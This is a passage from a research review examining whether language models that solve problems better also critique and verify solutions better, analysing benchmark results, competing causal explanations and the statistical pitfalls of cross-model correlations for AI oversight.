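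| Problems | Average success rate | What happens to critique scores as solving improves |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% to 30% | In mathematics they rise at first and level off at about 65%; in the other subjects they stay flat |
| Medium | 40% to 50% | They rise steadily, with r above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80% to 90% | They rise steadily until models solve about 90%, then much faster |

On easy problems in *Variation in Verification*, better solvers are also better critics up to a solving score of about 90%. Above that, models with almost the same solving score can differ widely as critics. On the easiest mathematics problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their critique scores differed by about 10 points. The paper's summary is less specific and describes the relation on easy problems as saturated or absent.

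The researchers think these differences come from something other than solving ability, such as whether a critic notices subtle mistakes. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that easy problems don't show which model is the better solver. Qwen3-32B is clearly better on harder problems. If both models solve almost 100% of an easy set, differences in their critique scores can't correlate with their solving scores, even if the same underlying ability causes both critique and solving performance.

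The hard problems are better evidence that critique can stop improving while solving continues to improve, because solving scores on them still separate the models. On one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as critics. The researchers suggest that a critic needs fairly strong solving ability before it can judge such problems reliably, and that neither model had reached that level. Fifteen models are too few to show where that level is or whether critique would start improving again above it.

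On hard language-reasoning problems, critics scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. The researchers think critics solve the question themselves and compare answers, and many of these questions have only three or four possible answers. Suppose there are three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right answer and accept about half of the wrong answers, the ones that match its own. Its true positive rate is then 0 and its true negative rate 50%, for a score of 25%.

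Critics accepted more correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they caught had no clear relation to difficulty. The exceptions were two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length, which caught more errors on easier problems. The main patterns also held with a much larger Qwen3 model and with other prompts.

So a correlation from a single benchmark depends partly on how hard its problems are for the models. The r tends to be high when most of the models find the problems moderately hard, and low when nearly all of them solve the problems. The RealCritic correlations, which were lowest on GSM8K, fit this pattern.

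### How the solver's strength changes the correlation

How well a model critiques solutions depends as much on which model wrote them as on the problems. *Variation in Verification* compared solvers on the same problems, using only those on which every solver had made at least one mistake. Most critics recognized correct solutions well regardless of the solver, but they caught a much smaller share of wrong ones when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

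To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for three kinds of obvious fault in wrong solutions: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Stronger solvers made fewer of them. Their wrong solutions more often followed a consistent line of reasoning from an early mistake, such as an overlooked case, which gives a critic less to notice.

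The researchers found that GPT-4o's lead over the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in catching errors shrank as the solvers got stronger, because both critics missed most of the stronger solvers' errors. The correlation between solving and critique ability would probably also be weaker on a benchmark containing only strong solvers' mistakes. Those mistakes matter most for overseeing advanced models, and a correlation measured on weaker solvers' work may not apply to them.

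The choice of solver can reverse the order of two critics. On the original JudgeBench pairs, which GPT-4o wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and GPT-4o 56.6%. Tan and colleagues then built 270 new pairs from Claude's answers, on which GPT-4o scored 53.9% and Claude 44.8%. Each set contained questions that the model writing the pairs had answered inconsistently, so the set was especially hard for that model to judge. A study that used only one of the two sets would therefore give a misleading residual for at least one of these models.

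### Newer models and the limits of agreement

The larger studies agree on the general trend, but they share too many models to count as independent confirmations. Of the 11 critics in the study by Chen and colleagues, eight are also in *Variation in Verification*, and eight are among the 21 that Lu and colleagues tested. Most of these models date from 2024, and none is close to the best models today. The proof-judging results from 2026 are more relevant to current models, and their correlation of 0.68 is somewhat lower than most of the overall figures here.

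A recent paper, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, compares how accurately models check and solve problems, rather than how the two skills correlate. Across several model families and benchmarks, models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and often missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit grading criteria made their verdicts more accurate. These results are compatible with a high correlation, since correlation doesn't depend on the average level of the scores. But they support the view that critics of many kinds are weakest at catching errors.

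*Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (Yin, 2026) tested how models respond when asked to check a claim. Only seven of 300 responses to tasks with enough information carried out an actual diagnostic check, and all seven were on a task about a survey that mostly reached an app's most active users. When told to ask for missing evidence in three other tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model kept asking and withheld a conclusion in 11 of 15 cases, the 14-billion model in none and the 32-billion model in five. This is weak evidence that careful checking doesn't rise steadily with model size, because the experiment used only six tasks and didn't measure problem-solving scores.

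## Why might the two skills rise together?

Better solvers may be better critics because they solve the problem themselves and compare answers. They may also use the same knowledge in both roles, or be better at most tasks. Tests on individual questions show that critics judge solutions much less accurately when they can't answer the question themselves, and that giving them a correct reference answer removes most of this weakness. But critics also accept many wrong solutions that comparing answers should have exposed, so comparison is only part of the explanation.

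### Three explanations and their predictions

Under the first explanation, solving and comparing, a critic works out its own answer and accepts the given solution if the answers match. In the cosine problem, it would get 152 and reject the solution's answer of 28 without having to read step 2. Critique would then depend directly on solving, so a critic should do badly on problems it can't solve, and giving it the right answer should recover most of the lost accuracy.

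Under the shared-knowledge explanation, both skills use the same facts and reasoning steps, and neither causes the other. A model that has wrongly learned that cos(180° − θ) equals cos θ will make that mistake when solving and miss it when checking, so its solutions and critiques should share errors. The model could still check a solution it would never have found, as long as it has learned every rule the solution uses.

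The general-capability explanation is that larger models, better data and more training raise scores on most tasks, including problem-solving and critique. The two skills could then rise together even if they had little in common. If this explains the correlation, it should weaken among models of equal general capability.

More than one explanation can be true. Testing one model question by question helps to separate the explanations because the model's general capability stays fixed.

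### Judges with and without the right answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether critics fail to judge answers correctly when they can't answer the questions themselves. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and analysts with degrees in finance marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, under three conditions: with no reference answer, with their own earlier answer as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected.

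The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. "Solved" and "failed" refer to whether the judge itself answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
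| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had failed. Assuming the right answer came first in half the pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly in about 89% of pairs on questions it had solved and 65% on those it had failed. The human reference reduced the gap in GPT-4o's agreement score between these two groups of questions from 0.48 to 0.09.

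The reference could even matter more than a difference in problem-solving ability. Qwen2.5-7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

These results would be expected if a judge solves the question itself and then compares answers, but three features of the design probably exaggerate them. The analysts saw the same human references when they marked the answers, which makes it easier for a judge with those references to agree with them. Some pairs also included the judge's own answer. When the judge had failed the question, that answer was wrong, so a judge that favored its own work would do worse for reasons unrelated to its ability to check answers. Harder questions may also be harder for any critic to judge, though in that case the human references would have helped less.

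The results with human references don't show whether the two skills rise together because judges solve the problem and compare answers, or because both skills draw on the same knowledge. The references contained the full working as well as the final answer, so a judge could match the answer, or it could learn a missing fact or formula and then check the steps. Giving some judges only the final answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

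Giving the judges their own earlier answers raised all five judges' agreement on questions they had solved, by 0.21 in Phi-4's case. This should have changed little if judges already solved every problem and compared answers, so they don't always work out a reliable answer of their own before deciding. On questions they had failed, seeing their own answers mostly made them slightly worse, as we would expect if they compared the answers they were judging with a wrong one.

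Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong reference answers. The judges then rejected more correct answers, but reference answers to unrelated questions did not have this effect. A plausible wrong answer can therefore do more harm than no answer.

In the mathematics and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a judge that relied on it would have rejected every correct solution to that problem. In some cases, though, judges detected the error and overrode the reference, so they were doing more than comparing answers with it.

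### Solving mistakes inside critiques

Critiques sometimes show directly that the critic solved the problem. *Variation in Verification* looked for this in GPT-4o's critiques of correct solutions, using GPT-4.1-mini to check whether GPT-4o had worked out any of the solution itself and, if so, whether it had made a mistake.

On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained such a mistake, and the share was lower on easier problems. In these cases the critic seems to have rejected a correct answer because its own was wrong.

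GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in the other 61% of wrongful rejections. Even the 39.1% probably overstates the role of solving and comparing, because the instructions counted implicit and partial solutions. If GPT-4o misapplied a rule while checking a single step and stated what it thought was true, that could count as a solving mistake, although shared knowledge also predicts such errors. The figure also covers only one critic and only correct solutions.

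### What comparing answers can't explain

If critics judge solutions by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, weak solvers should reject too many correct solutions. For example, a critic that always works this way and solves 60% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems will accept about 60% of the correct solutions. It will also reject nearly all the wrong ones, unless it happens to make the same mistake as the solver.

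Part of this prediction holds, since better solvers in the study by Lu and colleagues stood out mostly by accepting more right solutions.

The rest of the prediction fails badly. Weak critics such as Phi-2 rarely objected to anything, and even good solvers missed most of the errors in strong solvers' work. A critic that compared its own answer with the solver's would miss that many errors only if it usually reached the same wrong answer.

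More likely, the critic reads the solution first and accepts its faulty reasoning, as the smaller models did when they repeated and endorsed incorrect arguments in olympiad proofs.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found similar failures on much simpler material. Three models from 2023 answered 905 trivia questions and judged other models' answers. A critic that compared each answer with its own would accept no wrong answers to questions it had solved, and almost no right answers to questions it had failed. The percentages below come from the published counts.

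| Critic | Wrong answers accepted, questions it had solved (%) | Right answers accepted, questions it had failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 78 |
| PaLM-2 | 84 | 89 |

All six figures are far from zero. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 accepted most answers of either kind, so their figures in the second column probably reflect leniency more than knowledge.

GPT-4 was fairly strict where it knew the answer, but it still accepted most right answers where it had been wrong. It may have recognized answers that it couldn't recall, as people often do, or it may have been more lenient on unfamiliar topics. We can't tell these explanations apart because the counts don't include how many wrong answers it accepted on the questions it had failed. GPT-4's figure in the second column is also based on only 45 answers.

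Oh and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict, so the critics couldn't write out an answer before judging. Critics that reason first may more often compare their own answer with the one they are judging. In CriticBench, models correctly judged answers to some questions they couldn't solve, although guessing could account for many of these correct judgments.

Some verdicts may depend on how a solution is written. *From Calculation to Adjudication* reports that judges of mathematics solutions tended to favor stronger models even when those models' answers were wrong. Simple features of the text, such as the kinds of words it contained, predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions. This doesn't prove that style influenced the judges, because stronger models may write differently and also be right more often. But if style did influence them, that would help explain why judges so often miss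 strong solvers' errors.

### When checking takes less work than solving

For some problems, a critic can check an answer completely without being able to find one. A standard example is 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable is either true or false. The puzzle consists of clauses with three conditions each, and at least one condition in every clause must hold. This example has four variables and eight clauses:

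| Clause | a, b, c true; d false | a, d true; b, c false |
|---|---|---|
| a or b or c | holds | holds |
| not a or b or d | holds | holds |
| not b or c or d | holds | holds |
| a or not c or d | holds | holds |
| not a or not b or not d | holds | holds |
| b or not c or not d | holds | holds |
| a or not b or not d | holds | holds |
| not a or b or c | holds | **fails** |

The first proposed solution is right, and a critic can confirm this by reading the eight clauses once. The second satisfies seven clauses but fails the last because a is true while b and c are false. The critic can reject it with certainty without knowing the right answer.

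A solver has to search for a combination that satisfies every clause. Four variables allow 16 combinations, and only the first proposal works. Each additional variable doubles the number, so 30 variables allow more than a billion. Good methods skip most of them, but no known method is fast on every large puzzle. Checking a proposed answer still takes only one pass through the clauses.

Similarly, a critic can check a completed Sudoku grid by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the original digits are unchanged. It doesn't need to know how anyone found the solution.

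A critic has no such shortcut on a factual question. One trivia question was which element has the symbol Cs. A critic that doesn't know the answer is caesium can't work it out by inspecting the word "caesium" or the word "cobalt".

### Which tasks were easier to check?

Lu and colleagues found that critics generally did better on tasks that were easier for solvers, but their nine datasets showed this kind of division into two groups.

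| Easier to check relative to solving | Harder to check relative to solving |
|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | MMLU STEM |
| 3SAT | MMLU social sciences |
| Sudoku | CSQA (commonsense questions) |
| | Matrix multiplication |

In the first group, verdict accuracy was higher relative to solving accuracy, and verifier gains were larger. The ratio of the two accuracies is a weak measure, because it is inflated on tasks that solvers find hard. If solvers get 20% right, a critic that rejects every solution has a verdict accuracy of 80%, four times the solving accuracy. The larger gains are better evidence, since a critic can't produce a gain by giving every solution the same verdict.

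Lu and colleagues attribute the division to how much work or knowledge checking requires. Sudoku and 3SAT can be slow to solve but are quick to check. For the science, social science and commonsense questions, a critic needs essentially the same knowledge as a solver. The earlier *Mind the Gap* also found that models could improve their own answers on Sudoku but not on factual recall.

They say that there is also no shortcut for checking a matrix product, which is nearly true for 4 × 4 matrices. A critic can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random column of numbers and compare the results, but this still takes 48 multiplications, compared with 64 to recompute the product the usual way.

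The explanation is less convincing for the actual 3SAT puzzles, which had only two to eight variables and two to eight clauses. A random guess satisfies a clause with three different variables seven times in eight, so it solves a typical random eight-clause puzzle about a third of the time. (The example above has unusually few solutions.) The sudokus had only 12 empty cells, most of which a careful solver could probably fill in directly. Solving these puzzles took little search, so search can't explain much of the difference.

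A simpler possibility is that the puzzles contain everything a critic needs. The rules are in the question, and the critic checks a solution by applying them one at a time. This could also help critics on GSM8K, where they can redo each line of arithmetic.

AIME is harder to classify. Lu and colleagues suspect that some models had seen similar problems in training, and the dataset includes past competitions going back to 1983. A critic that remembered an answer could compare it with the given one, which would make AIME look easier to check than it is.

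### Writing well and judging poorly

On some tasks, models show the opposite imbalance: they produce good answers but can't reliably tell them from bad ones. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is common in AI models and rare in people. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human workers on 13 language datasets, including summaries, dialogue and commonsense questions. In one version of each task, the models and workers wrote an answer, which human raters marked as acceptable or not. In the other, they had to choose the right answer from several options.

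On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models wrote better answers than people but was less accurate at choosing the correct option. On seven, this was true of both models. The models' accuracy depended heavily on how difficult the wrong options were. When GPT-4 had to choose a summary of a news article, its accuracy was 100% if the other options were clearly off topic and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed fairly steady.

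West and colleagues also asked models about their own writing. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story about three people who spend years sketching designs for a house. When asked how many designs the story mentions, it answered one. Models often made errors like this. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would answer such questions about their own work almost perfectly.

Solving the task and comparing answers doesn't help a critic much when it judges summaries. An article has many good summaries, so even an excellent one by the critic won't match any of the options. A writer can also leave out a detail it is unsure of, while a critic has to decide whether a given detail is true. A model could therefore need less knowledge to write accurate summaries than to judge existing ones.

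These results are compatible with the correlation across models. West and colleagues compared models with people, and GPT-4 could judge worse than a person who writes equally well and still judge better than GPT-3.5. The study included only two models, both from 2023, which is too few to determine how writing and judging vary together across models.

### Which explanation fits which task?

The idea that critics solve the problem themselves and compare answers fits best when a problem has one short answer that takes several steps to reach, as in much of mathematics and finance. Judges do badly on questions they get wrong themselves, correct references help them a lot, and the mistakes they make when solving also appear in their critiques. The same idea explains the below-chance scores on hard multiple-choice reasoning questions in *Variation in Verification*. But even on problems with short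 answers, critics miss many errors that a comparison would catch, so they must often judge in some other way.

For factual questions, it is hard to tell whether a critic answers the question itself and compares the results, or whether critique and problem solving draw on the same knowledge. The whole solution is a single fact, so a model that knows it can both answer the question and check an answer. The difference may not matter much here, because training a critic to judge such answers better would probably require teaching it facts that also help it answer.

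Shared knowledge seems a better explanation for proofs, which have no final answer to match. A critic must know whether each step follows and how much justification a proof needs, and a solver needs the same knowledge to write one. Ospanov and colleagues found that reference solutions and marking schemes barely improved the grading of olympiad proofs. If critics mainly lacked a solution to compare with, reference solutions should have helped a great deal, as they did in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. However, a reference proof may use a different approach from the proof being graded, which would limit its value under either explanation.

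A critic can check a proposed solution to a large 3SAT puzzle or sudoku without solving the puzzle itself. If better solvers also check these solutions more accurately, the likely reasons are general capability or shared basic skills, such as reading carefully and keeping track of many small facts. These should be among the easiest tasks for training a critic without also training a better solver. The small puzzles that Lu and colleagues used can't test this properly, because they are easy to solve as well as to check.

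General capability is the hardest explanation to test using single questions. It can't explain why GPT-4o judged better on questions it had solved, since its general capability didn't change between questions. But it could account for much of the correlation across models. Even if each model were equally good at judging questions it could and couldn't solve, stronger models could still be better at both solving and judging, which would make the two scores correlate.

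This explanation predicts a weaker correlation among models of similar general capability. Some results seem to fit, such as the near-zero correlation among the strongest provers on AdvancedMathBench. But a narrow range of solving scores would weaken the correlation under any of the three explanations, and models with equal solving scores on one set of problems may still differ in general capability. A better test would match models on a broad range of other tasks and then measure how strongly their solving and critique scores correlate.

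## What can a correlation across models show about separating the skills?

A correlation across existing models shows how solving and critique vary together under the training methods developers have used so far. Whether high or low, it can't show whether new training could raise one skill without the other, because different causes can produce the same correlation. Correlations are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a higher critique score reflects anything more than a generally stronger model.

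### Two causes of the same correlation

Suppose that a general capability, G, raises solving and critique equally, and that each skill also has an independent part of its own:

solving = G + s

critique = G + c

Let G have a variance of 1 across models, and let s and c have a variance of 0.25 each. Each score then has a variance of 1.25, and the two scores share only G, so

r = 1 / √(1.25 × 1.25) = 0.8

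We call this causal model A. If one unit is 10 percentage points and the average score is 50 on both tests, a language model with G = +1, s = −0.3 and c = +0.5 scores 57 at solving and 65 at critique. Training that raised c by one more unit would raise its critique score to 75 without changing its solving score.

In causal model B, critique depends on solving directly, perhaps because the critic solves each problem and compares answers:

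critique = 0.8 × solving + e

If solving again has a variance of 1.25 and e has a variance of 0.45, critique also has a variance of 1.25 and r is again 0.8. But to raise critique by 10 points through solving, a developer would now have to raise solving by 12.5 points.

Problem-solving ability could also depend on critique ability, because many recent models appear to check their work while solving.

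| | Causal model A | Causal model B | Reverse of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the link | General capability raises both skills | Solving raises critique | Critique raises solving |
| r | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Change in solving when training raises critique by 10 points | 0 | +12.5 | +8 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, all three produce exactly the same scatter of points. Testing a million language models would give a very precise r but would not distinguish the three.

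The table assumes that e in causal model B is only luck in the test. If part of e is a real skill, such as noticing small slips, training could raise that part and improve critique without improving solving, even in causal model B. So whether the two skills can be separated depends on whether some of the scatter around the line is trainable skill, which r doesn't measure.

Both high and low values of r can be misleading about whether the skills can be separated. In causal model A, if all developers used nearly the same training recipe, s and c might each have a variance of only 0.01. This would make r 0.99, yet training c would work just as well as before. In causal model B, a noisy critique test that gave e a variance of 3 would lower r to 0.46, even though critique would depend on solving as much as before. If every developer adopted a method that raised critique by 20 points without changing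 solving, the method would have succeeded completely at decoupling the skills, but r would stay the same.

Residuals need similar care, because a model can lie well above the fitted line partly because it solves problems poorly for its general capability. For the language model with a solving score of 57 and a critique score of 65, the line predicts a critique score of 55.6, so the residual is +9.4. The model's critique-specific part contributes only 5 points of this. Most of the rest comes from its weak solving-specific part, which lowers its solving score and so makes the line's prediction too low.

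### How the choice of models changes r

Most of the comparisons so far use between 4 and 21 models. For the 95% interval around an r of 0.8 to exclude 0.7, a study would need about 75 independent models, and more in practice because many models are related. Nine of the 15 models in Lin and colleagues' CriticBench comparison are Llama-2 or Vicuna models, and Vicuna models are LLaMA models with further training. If the 15 carried only as much information as eight independent models, the interval around an r of 0.8 would widen from 0.48–0.93 to 0.22–0.96.

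*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a general form of this problem, the hypothesis that models with shared components tend to produce correlated outputs. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a common cause of the scores of models derived from it. They use scores from more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks to infer a causal order from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. A correlation alone cannot show causal order, but their inference depends on assumptions such as linear effects, and none of the three factors is critique.

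A single outlier can create most of a correlation. If ten models have unrelated solving and critique scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test, adding one model that scores 30 points above their average on both raises r from 0 to 0.77.

Testing only similar models lowers the correlation. If r is 0.8 across all models, it drops to 0.55 among models whose solving scores vary half as much, and to 0.32 among those that vary a quarter as much, even though the slope stays the same. In the AdvancedMathBench results, r was 0.68 across 11 configurations but 0.08 among the nine best provers. The proving scores of those nine vary a little over half as much as those of all 11, so the narrower range alone would lower r to about 0.47. The interval around 0.08 runs from −0.62 to 0.71, so the narrower range could explain the result, but the link could also really disappear among strong provers.

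Pooling model families can reverse the correlation found within each family. Suppose three sizes of one family score 30, 40 and 50 at solving and 50, 55 and 60 at critique, while three sizes of another score 50, 60 and 70 at solving and 40, 45 and 50 at critique. Within each family r is 1, but across all six models it is −0.2. Differences within a family come mostly from size, and differences between families come mostly from training data and methods. The differences between families are more interesting for separating the skills because developers choose how they train, which is why the gap between Alibaba's general and mathematical Qwen models on ProcessBench is useful.

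### How noisy tests hide a link

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models, and the rest is noise. Noise lowers the correlation between two tests:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a perfect correlation between the skills would be measured as only about 0.75. A true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.45, which someone might take as evidence that the skills are fairly separate.

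Researchers rarely report the reliability of critique tests, although noise is a known problem. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain substantial noise, and they trace its sources using scores from more than 4,000 models. On CriticBench, critique scores from two different prompts correlated at only 0.61. If we treat that as the reliability of a single critique score, even a perfect correlation between critique ability and scores on an error-free solving test would appear as about 0.78. The CriticBench scores give a similar correlation, 0.80, so the underlying correlation could be much stronger than the observed one. This estimate is rough because changing the prompt may reveal real differences between models as well as noise.

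Errors that affect both tests raise r instead. If some models often ignore the required answer format, they will lose points on both solving and critique, so the two scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to either skill.

### A common factor behind most benchmarks

Causal model A assumes a general capability, and there is good evidence that most benchmark scores follow a common factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and computed their principal components, which are weighted combinations of the scores. The first component is the combination on which the models differ most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

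The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (mainly in mathematics and code), and the third as programming. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

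Newer studies had similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a share of 79.4% for a recent set of frontier models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The figures in *One Capability or Many?* imply 12 benchmarks, which would produce a share of 79.4% if every pair correlated at about 0.78. An r of 0.80 between solving and critique is therefore about what we would expect from two ordinary benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a special link between these two skills.

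A large first component doesn't prove that a single ability causes all the scores, either. Causal model B would also produce one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a principal component analysis, unlike a model with explicit hidden factors, isn't a testable model of the data.

Accurate predictions across models don't settle whether the skills can be separated. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a system that takes many steps to complete a task) using only results from weaker models. They also published forecasts in advance and checked them against models released later. Such forecasts work as long as developers keep training models in broadly similar ways. A developer who deliberately trained critique alone would break that condition.

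The smaller components may come from developers specializing their models. Developers trained some of the 77 models, such as StarCoder, specifically on code, and programming came out as a separate component. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, but it also describes an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, called "Claudiness" after a profile common in Claude models, with strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics. If few developers have trained critique separately, we wouldn't expect a critique component to stand out, even if the skill is easy to train.

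Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how much such differences depend on training. They fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark. The first component's share rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. The average agreement between the rankings on two benchmarks, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

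This result suggests that much of what looks like special talent, when models are compared without equal training, may just be practice on similar tasks. If every model got the same critique training, today's outliers on critique tests might move back toward the trend line. But practice does change scores on particular tasks, and a developer who wants a better critic would rely on that effect. Zhang and colleagues measured each model on the benchmark it had trained for, and their comparison doesn't show whether that training also raised its other scores. None of the 24 benchmarks requires checking a worked solution.

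### Controlling for general capability

Causal models A and B do make different predictions once there is a third score for general capability. A partial correlation measures how closely solving and critique vary together after removing what a straight line on G predicts for each of them:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is solving, 2 is critique and 3 is the control score. In causal model A, a perfect measure of G correlates at 0.89 with both skills, and the partial correlation is 0. In causal model B, solving is still equal to G + s, but critique depends on G only through solving. The same measure therefore correlates at 0.89 with solving but only 0.72 with critique, and the partial correlation is 0.51.

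Real control scores are imperfect, and the last two rows of this table show how much that matters.

| Causal model and control score | Control and solving | Control and critique | Partial r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, perfect measure of G | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| B, perfect measure of G | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| A, measure of G with a reliability of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| B, control that is nearly another solving test | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

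A noisy control removes too little of the effect of general capability, so in causal model A the skills still seem linked although general capability explains the whole link. A control that consists mostly of problem-solving removes too much, and in causal model B it removes the dependence that researchers are looking for. Using the first control in A and the second in B makes the skills look more closely linked in A, although they are more closely linked in B.

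The second problem would be hard to avoid, because most standard benchmarks test models on answering questions. A researcher who controlled for them and found no remaining link would have learned only that skill at this set of problems doesn't help predict critique ability once general problem-solving skill is taken into account. A better control would include tasks that involve little problem-solving, such as predicting the next words of ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found that text prediction by base models predicted fairly well how they would rank after fine-tuning (0.78 on the same agreement scale). For instruction-tuned models, the kind researchers usually test as critics, agreement was only 0.51.

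Even with a perfect control, a study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.51 from zero.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (*Do Before You Judge*, 2025) calculated partial correlations between solving and judging across questions within each model, rather than across models. For each of 11 judges, they recorded whether it answered a question correctly and whether it judged another model's answer correctly. They controlled for whether that answer was right, which matters because the judges were biased toward accepting answers. Across three datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. However, judges that solved more questions also tended to judge better overall. The researchers conclude that judging is "largely independent" of solving.

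That goes too far, because correlations between yes-or-no outcomes often can't get near 1. If a judge solves 97% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 90%, the highest possible ordinary correlation is 0.53, even if it misjudges every question it failed to solve. Several judges came close to solving all of GSM8K, one of the three datasets. The correlations on MMLU Pro, a harder and much larger set of questions, are more informative and range from 0.13 to 0.29. They show a link within each model, though a fairly weak one.

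The correlation also depends on the judge's prompt. When Lin, Wei and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. The prompt raised them without any change to the models' training, so the usual correlation can't be a fixed property of the models.

### What Safetywashing gets right

Correlations are most useful for judging claims of progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that a safety benchmark that closely tracks general capability doesn't measure separate progress on safety. The paper gives 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of their scores on 12 standard benchmarks, and calculates its rank correlation with scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks. About half tracked capability closely. A company could train a larger model,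 get a higher score on one of these, and present the increase as a safety advance.

The argument applies to critics. If a new model scores 15 points higher on ProcessBench but is also better at nearly everything else, its developer hasn't shown progress specific to oversight. Ren and colleagues would also ask why anyone should work on a skill that will improve anyway as models get stronger. One possible answer, from Steinhardt, is that overseers need the skill before general progress in models would produce it.

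Their evidence on oversight is weaker than it looks because it comes from tests that don't measure critique. They report that a capability score correlates at 0.78 with GPQA and 0.89 with QuALITY, two benchmarks that researchers have used in oversight experiments. But models answer graduate-level science questions in GPQA and questions about long passages in QuALITY, and the capability score is made almost entirely from other question-answering tests, so the correlations aren't surprising.

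HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a given response contains made-up information, is the closest thing to a critique test in the study. Among chat models, the correlation between capability and judging varied by task. It was 0.89 for dialogue, 0.34 for summaries and 0.18 for answers to questions. With 26 models, the confidence intervals are roughly 0.77 to 0.95 for dialogue and −0.22 to 0.53 for answers to questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. We can't tell from these figures whether the low correlations mean that judging answers is a separate skill or that most of these models were bad at the test.

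*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found similarly mixed results when models judged whether responses were safe. On two test sets, their judging scores correlated at 0.62 and 0.68 on average with general and multilingual knowledge. The paper concludes that capability is "not indicative" of judging ability, because many models departed from the trend. Others might call these correlations strong. An r of 0.62 leaves about 62% of the variance unexplained, which is a lot for someone choosing a judge, but it still shows a clear tendency across models.

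The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of task. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. If one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a much better Brier score. Correction scores mix critique with problem-solving in a similar way.

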